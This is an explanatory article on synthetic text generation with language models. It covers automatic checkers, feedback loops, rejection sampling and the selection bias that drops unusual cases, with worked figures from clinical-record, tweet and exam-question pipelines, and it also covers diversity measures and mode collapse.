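# Synthetic text from language models: automatic checks, feedback loops, and the trade-off between diversity and acceptance

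## How automatic checks and feedback shape generated data

Synthetic data are examples that a computer program produces so that people don't have to collect or write them. For text, the program is now usually a large language model, which continues a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A researcher might ask the model for a thousand exam questions, product reviews or social media posts, then use them to train another model or to test one.

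Researchers generate text mostly because suitable human-written text is scarce or expensive. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the limited stock of human-written text, whose easy sources are running out, and the control that generation gives over style, difficulty and coverage. For examples that need human labels, *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) adds privacy constraints, the need for expert knowledge and the cost of annotation. Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto (2026), in *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets*, generated earthquake tweets instead of collecting them because Twitter (now X) had restricted access to its posts. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SeDi-Instruct*, cite prices of up to 15 US cents a word for high-quality language data, so a twenty-word item could cost three dollars. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in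 *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, paid about fifty cents for a thousand generated candidates.

Generated text is usually fluent, which makes its errors easy to miss. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had one expert read 200 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-3 had written, each with an input and an answer. The task made sense in 92% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and the task, input and answer were all acceptable in 54%. A newer model had the same problem. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B lists of facts to turn into health records. When they switched off the check on its output, the share of facts that came through correctly fell from 99% to 45%.

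Generated data can also be repetitive. A model that starts every call with an empty context tends to return to the same few likely answers, which researchers call mode collapse. Ensuring that each output is correct doesn't prevent this, since a thousand copies of one correct tweet are all correct. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists validity and diversity as separate qualities, with separate measures.

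### One order, followed through the loop

The earthquake tweets show how a program can check for both. Delos Reyes and colleagues begin with the target attributes, the properties an item must have, which here are a place name and a damage level from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A template inserts the two values into a prompt, along with a description of the damage scale. The generator, the language model that writes the items, then returns one tweet. The generator here is Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google.

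The tweet then goes to the checker, a program that accepts or rejects each item by fixed rules or thresholds. (Some systems use another language model, an LLM judge, instead.) The checker tests whether the tweet contains the place name, whether it resembles real tweets with the requested damage level, and whether its wording differs enough from the tweets already in the collection. A tweet that passes every check joins the collection; otherwise it goes back into the prompt with a short message for each failed check and an instruction to rewrite it. The rejected item and its messages make up the feedback text, and one cycle of generating, checking and giving feedback is a round.

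One order was for a tweet about San Francisco with no damage. The first tweet mentioned a tremor downtown and carried the hashtag #SanFrancisco, but it failed the location check because the rule requires the space in the name. The feedback repeated the tweet and stated that the location was missing. The next tweet named San Francisco in full but reported massive structural damage, so it failed the damage-level check. Delos Reyes and colleagues let the feedback accumulate, so the prompt then held both rejected tweets and both feedback messages. Two more attempts failed, and this order contributed nothing to the data.

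The feedback loop adds text to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. If the program resends the original prompt without the feedback, the procedure is called fresh resampling. This is the obvious alternative to a feedback loop, and it uses less compute per call because the prompt stays short.

Retries also make the phrase "acceptance rate" ambiguous. If a target fails three times and succeeds on the fourth attempt, the acceptance rate is 25% for generated items but 100% for targets. Both are legitimate measures, the first of how much generation the data required and the second of how much of the requested data was produced.

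### What rejection does to the mix

The feedback builds on an older and simpler procedure called rejection sampling, which means generating items and keeping only those that pass the checks. This removes the bad items and also changes the proportions among the good ones.

Take the case of a single try per item. The share of a kind of item among those accepted is proportional to its share in the output times its pass rate:

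share among accepted items = (share in output × pass rate) ÷ overall acceptance rate

Suppose a model generates 1,000 items, 800 of kind A and 200 of kind B. If the program accepts half of the A items and a tenth of the B items, it keeps 400 of A and 20 of B. The overall acceptance rate is 42%, and B's share falls from 20% of the output to just under 5% of the kept data.

The checker may have judged every item correctly, including the 180 rejected items of kind B, so reviewing the rejects one by one might reveal no errors. The mix changed only because the two kinds passed at different rates. If A and B had both passed 10% of the time, the program would have discarded 90% of its output but kept the same proportions of A and B.

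Cheng and colleagues observe that a language model fails most often when asked for rare or counter-intuitive combinations of facts, which its training text made unlikely. Discarding failures therefore removes unusual cases at a higher rate than common ones. This causes selection bias, a difference between the data requested and the data kept. They add that several tries with feedback can reduce the bias, but the data kept will match the requested mix only if every kind of case ends up with the same chance of passing.

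Generating more of B would raise its share of the kept data but lower the overall acceptance rate. For B to make up a fifth of the kept data in the example, it would have to be about 56% of the output, and overall acceptance would drop from 42% to 28%. The correction also requires knowing the pass rate of each kind beforehand, or at least keeping a record of what failed.

### Checks on one item and checks against the collection

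In the formula, each kind of item has a fixed pass rate. This is accurate for attribute checks, which depend only on the item itself. For example, whether a tweet contains the name of the town does not depend on when in the run it is checked.

Diversity checks compare each new item with those the program has already kept, so the results depend on the order of generation. Suppose a program rejects any item whose similarity to a kept item is above 0.85. Items A and C each have a similarity of 0.9 to item B, but only 0.7 to each other. If A or C is generated first, the program keeps both and rejects B. If B is generated first, the program keeps only B. Lingo and Chhajer note this dependence on order in their deduplication test. Order can also matter across runs. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can store its index of accepted items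 on disk and use it to reject near-copies in later runs.

Under a diversity check, the pass rate for a kind of text also changes as similar texts accumulate. The first tweet about a fallen chimney passes, but the fiftieth may be rejected as too similar to earlier ones. Because the check most often rejects the kind of text the generator writes most, it can reduce that kind's share of the data, which is the opposite of the attribute checks' effect. The size of this reduction depends on how the program measures similarity.

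### Shared words and shared meaning

The older family of measures counts words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, takes the word sequences of one text, usually those of one to four words, and computes what fraction of them also occurs in a reference text. It then combines the fractions for the different lengths by a geometric mean and penalises very short texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned this into a measure of sameness within a collection. Self-BLEU treats each text in turn as the candidate and all the others as references, and averages the scores:

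Self-BLEU = average, over all texts in the set, of BLEU(text, the rest of the set)

A higher score means that the texts are more alike. A checker can use the same calculation to score a new text against those already kept and reject it if the score exceeds a threshold. According to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of texts, which makes the full calculation impractical for large collections.

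A worse difficulty is that BLEU can miss paraphrases. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) gives the pair "It is very cold today" and "The weather is freezing today". They share "is" and "today" but no two-word sequence. BLEU on one- and two-word sequences is based on a geometric mean, so the zero for two-word sequences makes the whole score 0.00. A collection made of these two sentences would count as perfectly diverse. BLEU can also rank a sentence with a different meaning above a paraphrase. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) compare two candidates with "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", because the paraphrase shares only the word "cars" with the original, while the other candidate shares the opening "people like".

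Embedding similarity is the usual remedy. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning. The weather sentences score 0.76 on BERTScore, a related measure that compares embeddings word by word instead of using one vector per text.

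A similarity score of 0.76 may be high for one embedding model but not for another, because models differ in how they spread their scores. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) offers a sensible way to set a threshold. GPT-4.1 wrote 50 paraphrases of each statement in a set, the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 scored every pair within each group, and 95% of the pairs scored above 0.81. Rejecting everything above 0.81 should therefore catch nearly all rewordings.

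The line lets through about 5% of paraphrases, but their share of the accepted items also depends on how many the generator writes, as with kinds A and B. The paper's conclusion that at most 5% of accepted items are redundant paraphrases therefore does not follow. If 900 of 1,000 new items reword something already kept, roughly 45 of them pass. Even if all 100 fresh items pass too, nearly a third of the accepted items are redundant.

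### Passing each check and passing all of them

An item usually enters the data only if it passes every check. The share of items that pass them all depends on whether the checks reject the same items, so it cannot be calculated from the separate pass rates alone.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) planted faults in about a fifth of a set of question-and-answer pairs from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, then ran two LLM judges over the set. One judge looked for claims without support in the source text and passed 74% of the pairs. The other scored general quality and passed 49%. In total, 42% of the pairs passed both. Given the judges' separate pass rates, that figure would have been 49% if their rejections had overlapped completely, 24% if they had overlapped as little as possible, and 37%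 if the judges had been independent.

The gap between the separate pass rates and the joint rate widens with three or four checks, especially when the requirements conflict, for instance when the wording that satisfies the damage check is already used in all the other tweets. If three checks each pass 80% of items, as few as 40% may pass all three. The joint rate is therefore the important one to report, because the separate rates don't show how many items end up in the data set.

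### The price of a stricter threshold

A stricter diversity threshold yields more varied items but fewer of them for the same number of calls to the model. Kim and colleagues report that, for one method that measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.7 discards about half of the generated instructions and a limit of 0.85 discards about 20%. Using embedding similarity and the model GPT-5-mini, Lingo and Chhajer kept 869 of 1,000 ideas at a limit of 0.80, 950 at 0.85, 994 at 0.90 and 999 at 0.95. At 0.95, some of the late ideas were near-copies of early ones.

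The share of generated items that pass a diversity check falls during a run, because each kept item is one more that a new item might resemble. Kim and colleagues count 24,000 generated instructions for the first 10,000 kept under the 0.7 similarity limit, with a growing share rejected as the collection grows. Rejected items use as many tokens as accepted ones, so *Know When To Fold 'Em* checks solutions in stages while the model is still writing them and stops failing attempts early. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less predictable, can also help more items pass a diversity check.

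Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on what the data are for. Kim and colleagues chose the looser limit, spread similar instructions over different training batches, and reported 36% lower data costs and a 5.2% gain in accuracy for Llama-3-8B. They also used signals from training to replace the example instructions in the prompt, so the gain cannot be attributed to the threshold alone. Attribute checks can be too strict as well. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), the usual rule kept a generated program only if it passed all its tests. Moderately relaxing that rule, or adding a language model's judgement, recovered useful solutions and raised the share of problems the trained model solved at the first attempt by 2 to 4 points.

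### Where the overlap filter and the feedback came from

The filter with the 0.7 limit comes from *Self-Instruct* (December 2022), a method for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions without many human examples. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand. To generate each new batch, the program prompted the model with eight instructions, six from the human set and two from the model's earlier output. It kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, instructions that were too short or too long, and repeated inputs with conflicting answers. The process ended with 52,445 instructions.

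*Self-Instruct* already includes a feedback loop, but it returns only accepted items to the prompt, as examples to build on. It discards rejected items without giving the model the reason they failed.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023), one model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, up to four times, with all earlier answers and criticisms kept in the prompt. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, results improved by about 20 percentage points on average over a single attempt. The content of the criticism affected the results. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 when it rewrote without any. A rewrite could improve one aspect of an answer and damage another, so progress was not always steady.

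The method barely improved results on mathematics, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, which left nothing to repair. Madaan and colleagues saw gains of more than 5% when an external source could identify wrong answers. In a data-generation loop the checker is that external source, so the generator doesn't have to find its own mistakes. However, the generator gets corrected only on what the rules can measure. For example, the first fault recorded for the San Francisco tweet was a missing space.

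## Clinical records and the loss of unusual cases

A request for a clinical record can specify dozens of attributes, compared with two for an earthquake tweet, and researchers usually need a realistic mix of patients as well as correct individual records. Language models reproduce that mix poorly. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write hospital notes for NHS England, and the model gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. They now draw allergies at random from national prevalence rates and include them in the prompt. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, the models wrote 40 plastic-surgery consultations from prompts that didn't mention the patient's sex, and all 40 patients were women. Models trained to reason step by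 step have the same problem. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compares 36,000 generated patient descriptions with US disease statistics. OpenAI's o3-mini over- or under-represented at least one racial group by more than 20% in 14 of 18 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16.

Cheng and colleagues' system, CausalSynth (spelled "CasualSynth" in the paper's title), draws the facts of each case from a causal model instead of letting the language model choose them. The language model then writes up the facts, and the system checks the text against them. The writing step is the weak point, because failures on unusual cases can undo the mix of cases that the causal model produced.

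### Drawing the facts of a case

A causal model consists of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and a random draw:

value of variable i = f_i(values of its direct causes, random draw u_i)

The random draws are independent, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A program can therefore begin with the variables that have no causes and work forward until every variable has a value.

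In *SimSUM*, Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester (2024) built a small model of this kind for respiratory disease. A medical expert set the chance that each condition makes a patient short of breath, such as 0.9 for asthma and 0.3 for smoking, plus 0.05 for causes outside the model. Each cause acts independently, so a patient avoids the symptom only if every cause present fails to produce it. For a smoker with no other condition, the chance of breathlessness is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or about 34%. For a non-smoker whose only condition is asthma, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.10, or just over 90%. Nearly one in ten of these asthma patients therefore breathe normally. Their records are unusual but correct, and the data should contain them at that rate.

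Most of the results below come from ALARM, a standard causal model of patient monitoring in intensive care, with 37 variables and 46 arrows. Cheng and colleagues report that the facts they drew from it have the statistical structure it implies. Where two variables should be independent, their tests wrongly found a dependence about 5% of the time, as expected by chance. But they ran these tests on the facts before a language model wrote anything, so the result doesn't cover the data left after checking.

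### Writing, checking and correcting

The prompt lists every fact as a numbered requirement. The generator first writes a checklist of the facts it must include, then the record, using two previously accepted records as examples. The checker extracts the facts from the finished text. For facts with fixed values, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure range, it uses keyword and pattern rules. For facts that can be worded in different ways, such as the severity of a symptom, it uses DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model that scores how strongly the text implies the required fact. A score of 0.85 or more counts as a match. On ALARM, the whole checker agreed with human annotators in 97.8% of cases.

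A record passes only if every extracted fact matches the order. Otherwise the program adds each mismatch to the prompt, with the required value and the value found in the text. If the order gives a temperature of 39°C and the record reports no fever, the prompt includes both findings and an instruction to rewrite the record. The program discards the failed text but keeps the order, so a hard case is retried rather than replaced by an easier one. After ten failed tries, the program logs the case.

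### Why the text drifts towards typical cases

A language model learns from its training text which words tend to follow which. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person with a high income and low spending. If most texts pair high incomes with high spending, the model assigns a low probability to low spending when it writes that part of the person's record. Listing the fact in the prompt raises that probability, but the learned association remains. The resulting errors are systematic because they mostly turn unusual cases into typical ones.

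Recent experiments differ on how strong this tendency is. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in one central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one version and conflicted with them in the other. Llama-3.1-70B, which Cheng and colleagues also used, reported the conflicting claims faithfully 26 percentage points less often than the agreeing ones. The gap was only 7 points for the smaller 8B version. Many of the conflicting claims were false or offensive, however, and there is less reason for a model to misreport a patient who is merely unusual.

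Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found that models were almost as faithful to false facts as to true ones. Nine open-weight models wrote short texts from one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, and some of the inputs contained false names or dates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the texts were only 0.05 points less faithful when the facts were false. With a less reliable LLM judge, the difference was 0.18, which suggests that some of the effect in other studies could come from the judge. Some texts still clearly departed from the input. For example, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date.

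Even a weak tendency can matter in a long record. At the first try, Llama-3.1-70B wrote 82% of typical ALARM records correctly but only 18% of unusual ones. All 37 facts have to be right, so if errors on different facts were independent, these rates would correspond to an accuracy per fact of 99.5% and 95.5%. A difference of four points per fact is enough to produce the whole gap. (This doesn't fit the test in which only 45% of facts came through without the checker. At that accuracy, a record with 37 facts would almost never pass.)

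### The formula for several tries

Let p_k be the chance that try k succeeds, given that all earlier tries failed. A case fails altogether only if every try fails, so its chance of success within K tries, written φ_K, is

φ_K = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_K)

Suppose the program places M orders and a share q of them are for one kind of case. It places M × q such orders and fills about M × q × φ_K of them. Dividing by the total number of filled orders removes M:

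kept share = (ordered share × φ_K) ÷ (average φ_K over all orders)

This is the one-try formula with the pass rate replaced by the chance of success within K tries.

If every case had at least some fixed chance p at each try, φ_K would be at least 1 − (1 − p)^K. As K grows, this bound approaches 1 for all cases and the bias disappears, but that may take many tries. A case with a constant 5% chance needs 90 tries to reach 99%, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the chance may be far smaller for very unusual cases.

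### What ten tries recover

Cheng and colleagues divided the ALARM orders into typical and unusual ones by how probable each combination of facts is under the causal model. The table shows the share of orders filled within a given number of tries.

| Generator | Cases | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Typical | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Unusual | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
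| Qwen-2.5-72B | Typical | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Unusual | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | Typical | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unusual | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Typical | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Unusual | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The large models nearly close the gap, while the small ones still fail on about half of the unusual cases. These are older models, and current ones may start with a smaller gap. The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback text, since ten tries without feedback, each with an 18% chance of success, would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

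The share of unusual orders can be calculated from the success rates. Llama-3.1-70B filled 82% of ordinary orders, 18% of unusual orders and 66% of all orders on the first try. If w is the share of unusual orders, then 0.82 × (1 − w) + 0.18 × w = 0.66, so w = 0.25. The first-try rates for the other three models also imply about a quarter.

Of 1,000 orders, 750 were typical and 250 unusual. One try fills 615 of the typical orders and 45 of the unusual ones, so unusual cases make up about 7% of the kept data instead of 25%. Ten tries fill about 742 and 220, which raises the unusual share to about 23%. Cheng and colleagues measure the bias by total variation distance, which for two groups is the change in the share of either one. Their values for this model, 0.18 after one try and 0.02 after ten, match this calculation.

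The figures agree less well for Llama-3-8B. After ten tries, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.07, close to the reported 0.08, but after one try it gives 0.22, well below the reported 0.38. Either the mix also shifted within the two groups or the figures come from different calculations.

The paper is also inconsistent about the mix of orders. In a cost estimate, it gives the ALARM mix as 94% typical and 6% unusual. With that mix, Llama-3.1-70B would have filled 78% of all orders at the first try, not 66%, so this mix and the one with 25% unusual orders can't both apply to the table. The share of unusual orders falls by a similar proportion either way, from 6% to 1.4% of the kept data after one try, or from 25% to 7%.

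The same loss occurs outside medicine. *DART-Math* (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a widely used set of synthetic solutions to mathematics problems, and found that the share of the hardest problems was 51% lower than in the original problem set.

Losing unusual combinations can also create correlations that the causal model doesn't contain. Suppose income and spending are independent in the model and each is high in half of all cases, so the four combinations are equally common. Suppose also that the generator succeeds with 90% of the orders for three of the combinations, but with only 30% of the orders for high income and low spending. In the kept data, 75% of the high-income people are then high spenders, compared with 50% of the low-income people. A researcher analysing these data would find an effect of income on spending, even though every record is correct.

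### When feedback increases the bias

Cheng and colleagues also offer a proof that feedback never increases selection bias, which they call Theorem 2. Here they measure the bias by the chi-squared distance between the ordered and the kept mix:

χ² = sum over all kinds of case of (kept share − ordered share)² ÷ ordered share

Inserting the formula for the kept share gives

χ² = variance of φ_K ÷ (average φ_K)²

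so the distance depends only on how widely the success rates spread relative to their average. According to the theorem, this distance is never larger after K tries than after one. The proof assumes that a case's chance of success doesn't fall from one try to the next, and that harder cases gain at least as much from feedback, in proportion, as easier ones. In symbols, φ_K ÷ φ_1 must not increase with φ_1.

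The theorem is false as stated. Take two equally common targets, A and B. On the first try, A succeeds with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.50. Within two tries, A succeeds with probability 1.00 and B with probability 0.75.

Both assumptions hold. A's second try always succeeds and B's has the same 50% chance as its first, so neither target is less likely to succeed on its second try. A's success rate grows by a factor of 2.2 and B's by 1.5, so A, the harder target, gains more. Yet A's share of the kept data moves from 47% to 57%, further from the intended 50%, and the chi-squared distance rises from about 0.003 to 0.020.

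The proof splits φ_K into the success rate on the first try and the gain from later tries. It wrongly treats that gain as a constant, which could be added to every success rate without changing the variance. In the example, the gain is 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B, and the variance grows 25-fold while the square of the average grows only about 3.4-fold.

The theorem holds if we add the condition that feedback never makes the harder target the easier one. With two targets, the kept mix depends only on the ratio of their success rates, and a ratio of 1 means no bias. The assumption about proportional gains ensures that the easier target's advantage shrinks, but the advantage can still reverse. In the example, the ratio of B to A falls from 1.11 to 0.75, which is a larger bias in the opposite direction. If the order of difficulty stays the same, the ratio can't fall below 1, so the bias can't grow.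 The argument extends to any number of targets, provided that targets with equal success rates at the start remain equal.

The two groups in the paper's table meet this condition. For Llama-3.1-70B, the ratio of the success rate on typical cases to that on unusual cases falls from 4.6 with one try to 1.1 with ten. Cases within each group could still change order without this showing in the averages. A case that usually fails because of one wrong number may need only one correction, so with more tries it could succeed more often than a case that initially fails less often but for a reason that is harder to fix.

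Averages also can't confirm or refute the assumption about successive tries, which Cheng and colleagues say their table verifies. For unusual cases with Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate per try works out at 18% on the first try, about 26% on the second and third, 21% on the fourth and fifth, and 16% after that. Taken at face value, these rates contradict the assumption, but the easier cases leave the loop early, so the average can fall even while the chance for each remaining case rises.

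### How strict the checker should be

All these success rates count what the checker accepted, and it sometimes accepts incorrect text. Cheng and colleagues varied the checker's threshold for facts stated in free wording and compared its decisions with human judgements on 500 samples. They again used Llama-3.1-70B on ALARM, with up to ten tries.

| Threshold | Correct samples that the checker accepted | Accepted samples that were correct | Accuracy of the kept data | Kept samples with an error the checker missed |
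|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.2% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 97.8% | 92.6% | 95.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.85 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 99.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 90.1% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 78.2% | 99.8% | 94.3% | 0.8% |

At 0.70 the checker lets errors through, while at 0.95 it rejects more than a fifth of the correct samples, which the generator then has to rewrite. Cheng and colleagues blame these needless rewrites for the fall in accuracy from 99.1% to 94.3%. The explanation is plausible, since each rewrite can introduce an error, but incomplete. Any new error has to get past the checker to reach the kept data, and at 0.95 the checker missed an error in only 0.8% of the kept samples. The lost accuracy must therefore come from facts that this measure doesn't cover, or the two columns must count errors differently.

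The choice of threshold also matters more than Cheng and colleagues suggest. They describe accuracy as stable at thresholds between 0.80 and 0.90, but their table shows a loss of almost four points at 0.80.

If a checker misses the same fraction of faulty records in typical and unusual cases, a larger share of the accepted records will be wrong among the unusual ones, because the generator makes more mistakes on them. Suppose the checker passes every correct record and one faulty record in a hundred, and the generator writes 82% of typical records and 18% of unusual ones correctly. Out of 10,000 first tries at typical cases, the checker accepts 8,200 correct records and 18 faulty ones, so 0.2% of the accepted records are wrong. Out of 10,000 first tries at unusual cases, it accepts 1,800 correct records and 82 faulty ones, so 4.4% are wrong.

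The error rate also tends to rise with the number of tries. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that easy tasks pass within a few tries, which leaves the tasks where a false pass is most likely. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine mathematics answers that an automatic checker had accepted. False passes made up 28% of these answers for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for five to eight.

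These retries were blind, and the clinical checker was much more accurate, but the pattern is still relevant to the 175 unusual records that tries two to ten add to the 45 from the first try. Feedback that states the missing value could even make false passes easier, because a generator can insert the required phrase and leave a contradictory sentence elsewhere in the record. A human audit should therefore sample late passes separately.

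### The log of failed cases

After ten tries, 12% of the unusual orders remain unfilled with Llama-3.1-70B and 42% with Llama-3-8B. If a program drops these cases without recording them, the finished data shows no sign of the bias. The CausalSynth log records the facts of every failed case, so users can compare what the program ordered with what it kept.

The log can be used to reweight the kept records. Weighting each record in proportion to 1 ÷ φ_K cancels φ_K in the formula and restores the ordered mix. After a single try with Llama-3.1-70B, a typical record gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.82, about 1.2, and an unusual one gets 1 ÷ 0.18, about 5.6. The 615 typical records then count as 750 and the 45 unusual ones as 250.

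The weights restore the proportions but not the missing variety. Each unusual record counts more than four times as much as a typical one, and so does any error in it. With 37 variables, hardly any exact combination occurs often enough to estimate its own success rate, so φ_K has to be estimated from groups of similar cases. The 45 unusual records that succeeded then also represent the 205 that failed, although they were probably the easiest of the unusual cases. If a kind of case never succeeded, it has no record to weight. With ten tries, the weight for unusual records drops to 1.1, which makes the correction much safer.

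Cheng and colleagues also use failures to decide where to direct more effort. In one version, Llama-3-8B writes the records and passes an unusual case to Llama-3.1-70B after three failures. They report that this cut the cost of running the larger model about elevenfold and left 4.8% of orders unfilled. The 4.8% figure doesn't follow from their table. Typical cases make up 94% of orders, and Llama-3-8B fails on 11% of them even after ten tries, so they alone would leave about 10% of orders unfilled.

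Another version puts three accepted records of similar unusual cases into the prompt as examples. This raised Llama-3-8B's success rate on unusual cases within ten tries from 0.58 to 0.74. It takes little extra effort, but it needs some accepted records to start from.

### Orders for flawed text

It can be as hard to get a language model to write badly as to get it to produce an unusual diagnosis. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *NaiAD*, built a set of 58,999 answers to user questions with advertisements worked into them. They wanted some answers to be deliberately flawed, because a program learning to judge such answers needs bad examples as well as good ones. But the generator, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to produce answers that were good in every respect.

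Each of these orders set target scores from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, how clearly the advertisement came across, and how likely a reader was to click on it. Among the first three targets, at least one had to be 4 or higher and at least one had to be 2 or lower. The generator wrote an answer and then scored it, acting as its own LLM judge. The program used rejection sampling, keeping an answer only if no score missed its target by more than 0.8 and the average miss was at most 0.5.

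Some answers were as bad as requested. For example, a freelance web developer in Pakistan who asked about income goals was told that exchange rates exist and that web development involves coding websites. But when human annotators scored a sample of 684 answers for relevance and coherence, most scores were between 4 and 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models rarely write incoherent or irrelevant text, even when asked to.

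The evidence here comes mainly from the sample scored by humans. Another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored the remaining answers, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted those scores to have the same average and spread as the human scores. Agreement between the two sets is therefore not independent confirmation. An order could also meet the rule with a low score for the advertisement alone, so not every flawed answer had to be irrelevant or incoherent.

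Self-scoring is nevertheless a poor check for this purpose. CausalSynth uses a separate program to extract the facts from the text and does not rely on the generator's own assessment of the record. In *NaiAD*, a fluent answer could be accepted when an incoherent one was requested, as long as the generator gave it a low score.

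## Ideas and exam questions with a memory of accepted items

A request for a clinical record fixes the facts in advance. A researcher who wants a thousand different exam questions or product ideas often doesn't specify what each one should contain. The language model then has to choose the content as well as the wording, and it tends to repeat its choices.

Lingo and Chhajer measured this with GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. They asked for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science 200 times, clearing the conversation after each request. By about the fiftieth batch, the model was repeating the same kinds of question with small changes. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% had an embedding similarity above 0.85 to a question from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas for sustainable packaging, so the amount of repetition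 depends heavily on the subject.

Their remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution (April 2026), keeps a memory of accepted items. The program compares new items with this memory and, before each batch, uses it to rewrite the prompt.

### Why separate requests get the same answers

Without a memory, every call starts from the same prompt and an empty context, so the 200th batch comes from the same probability distribution as the first. An idea with a 10% chance of appearing in any one batch will turn up in about 20 of the 200. The generator doesn't get worse during the run, but the collection that a new question might resemble keeps growing. Lingo and Chhajer's description of the repetition as a progressive loss of diversity is therefore slightly misleading.

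People working separately also repeat each other, but ideas from independent sessions with a model tend to be even less diverse, according to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, 52% of the answers were 37. They also told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A every time. It gave the correct percentages, however, when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call.

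Much of this narrowness comes from post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to those judgements. They argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative, which they call typicality bias. In their model, the reward for an answer y is

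reward(y) = quality(y) + α × log p(y)

plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Here p(y) is the probability of the answer under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Preference training aims for a high reward but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a weight β. The best solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to

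p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If all the answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common. Suppose the base model produces five equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. With γ = 3, the first joke's probability rises to 78% and those of the two rarest fall to about 1% each.

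Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same score for correctness, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. When the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above, the predicted chance of a higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. The answers may still have differed in quality, since typical text may also be clearer. The test also measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate of α can't be used to calculate γ, and the test supports only the direction of the effect, not its size.

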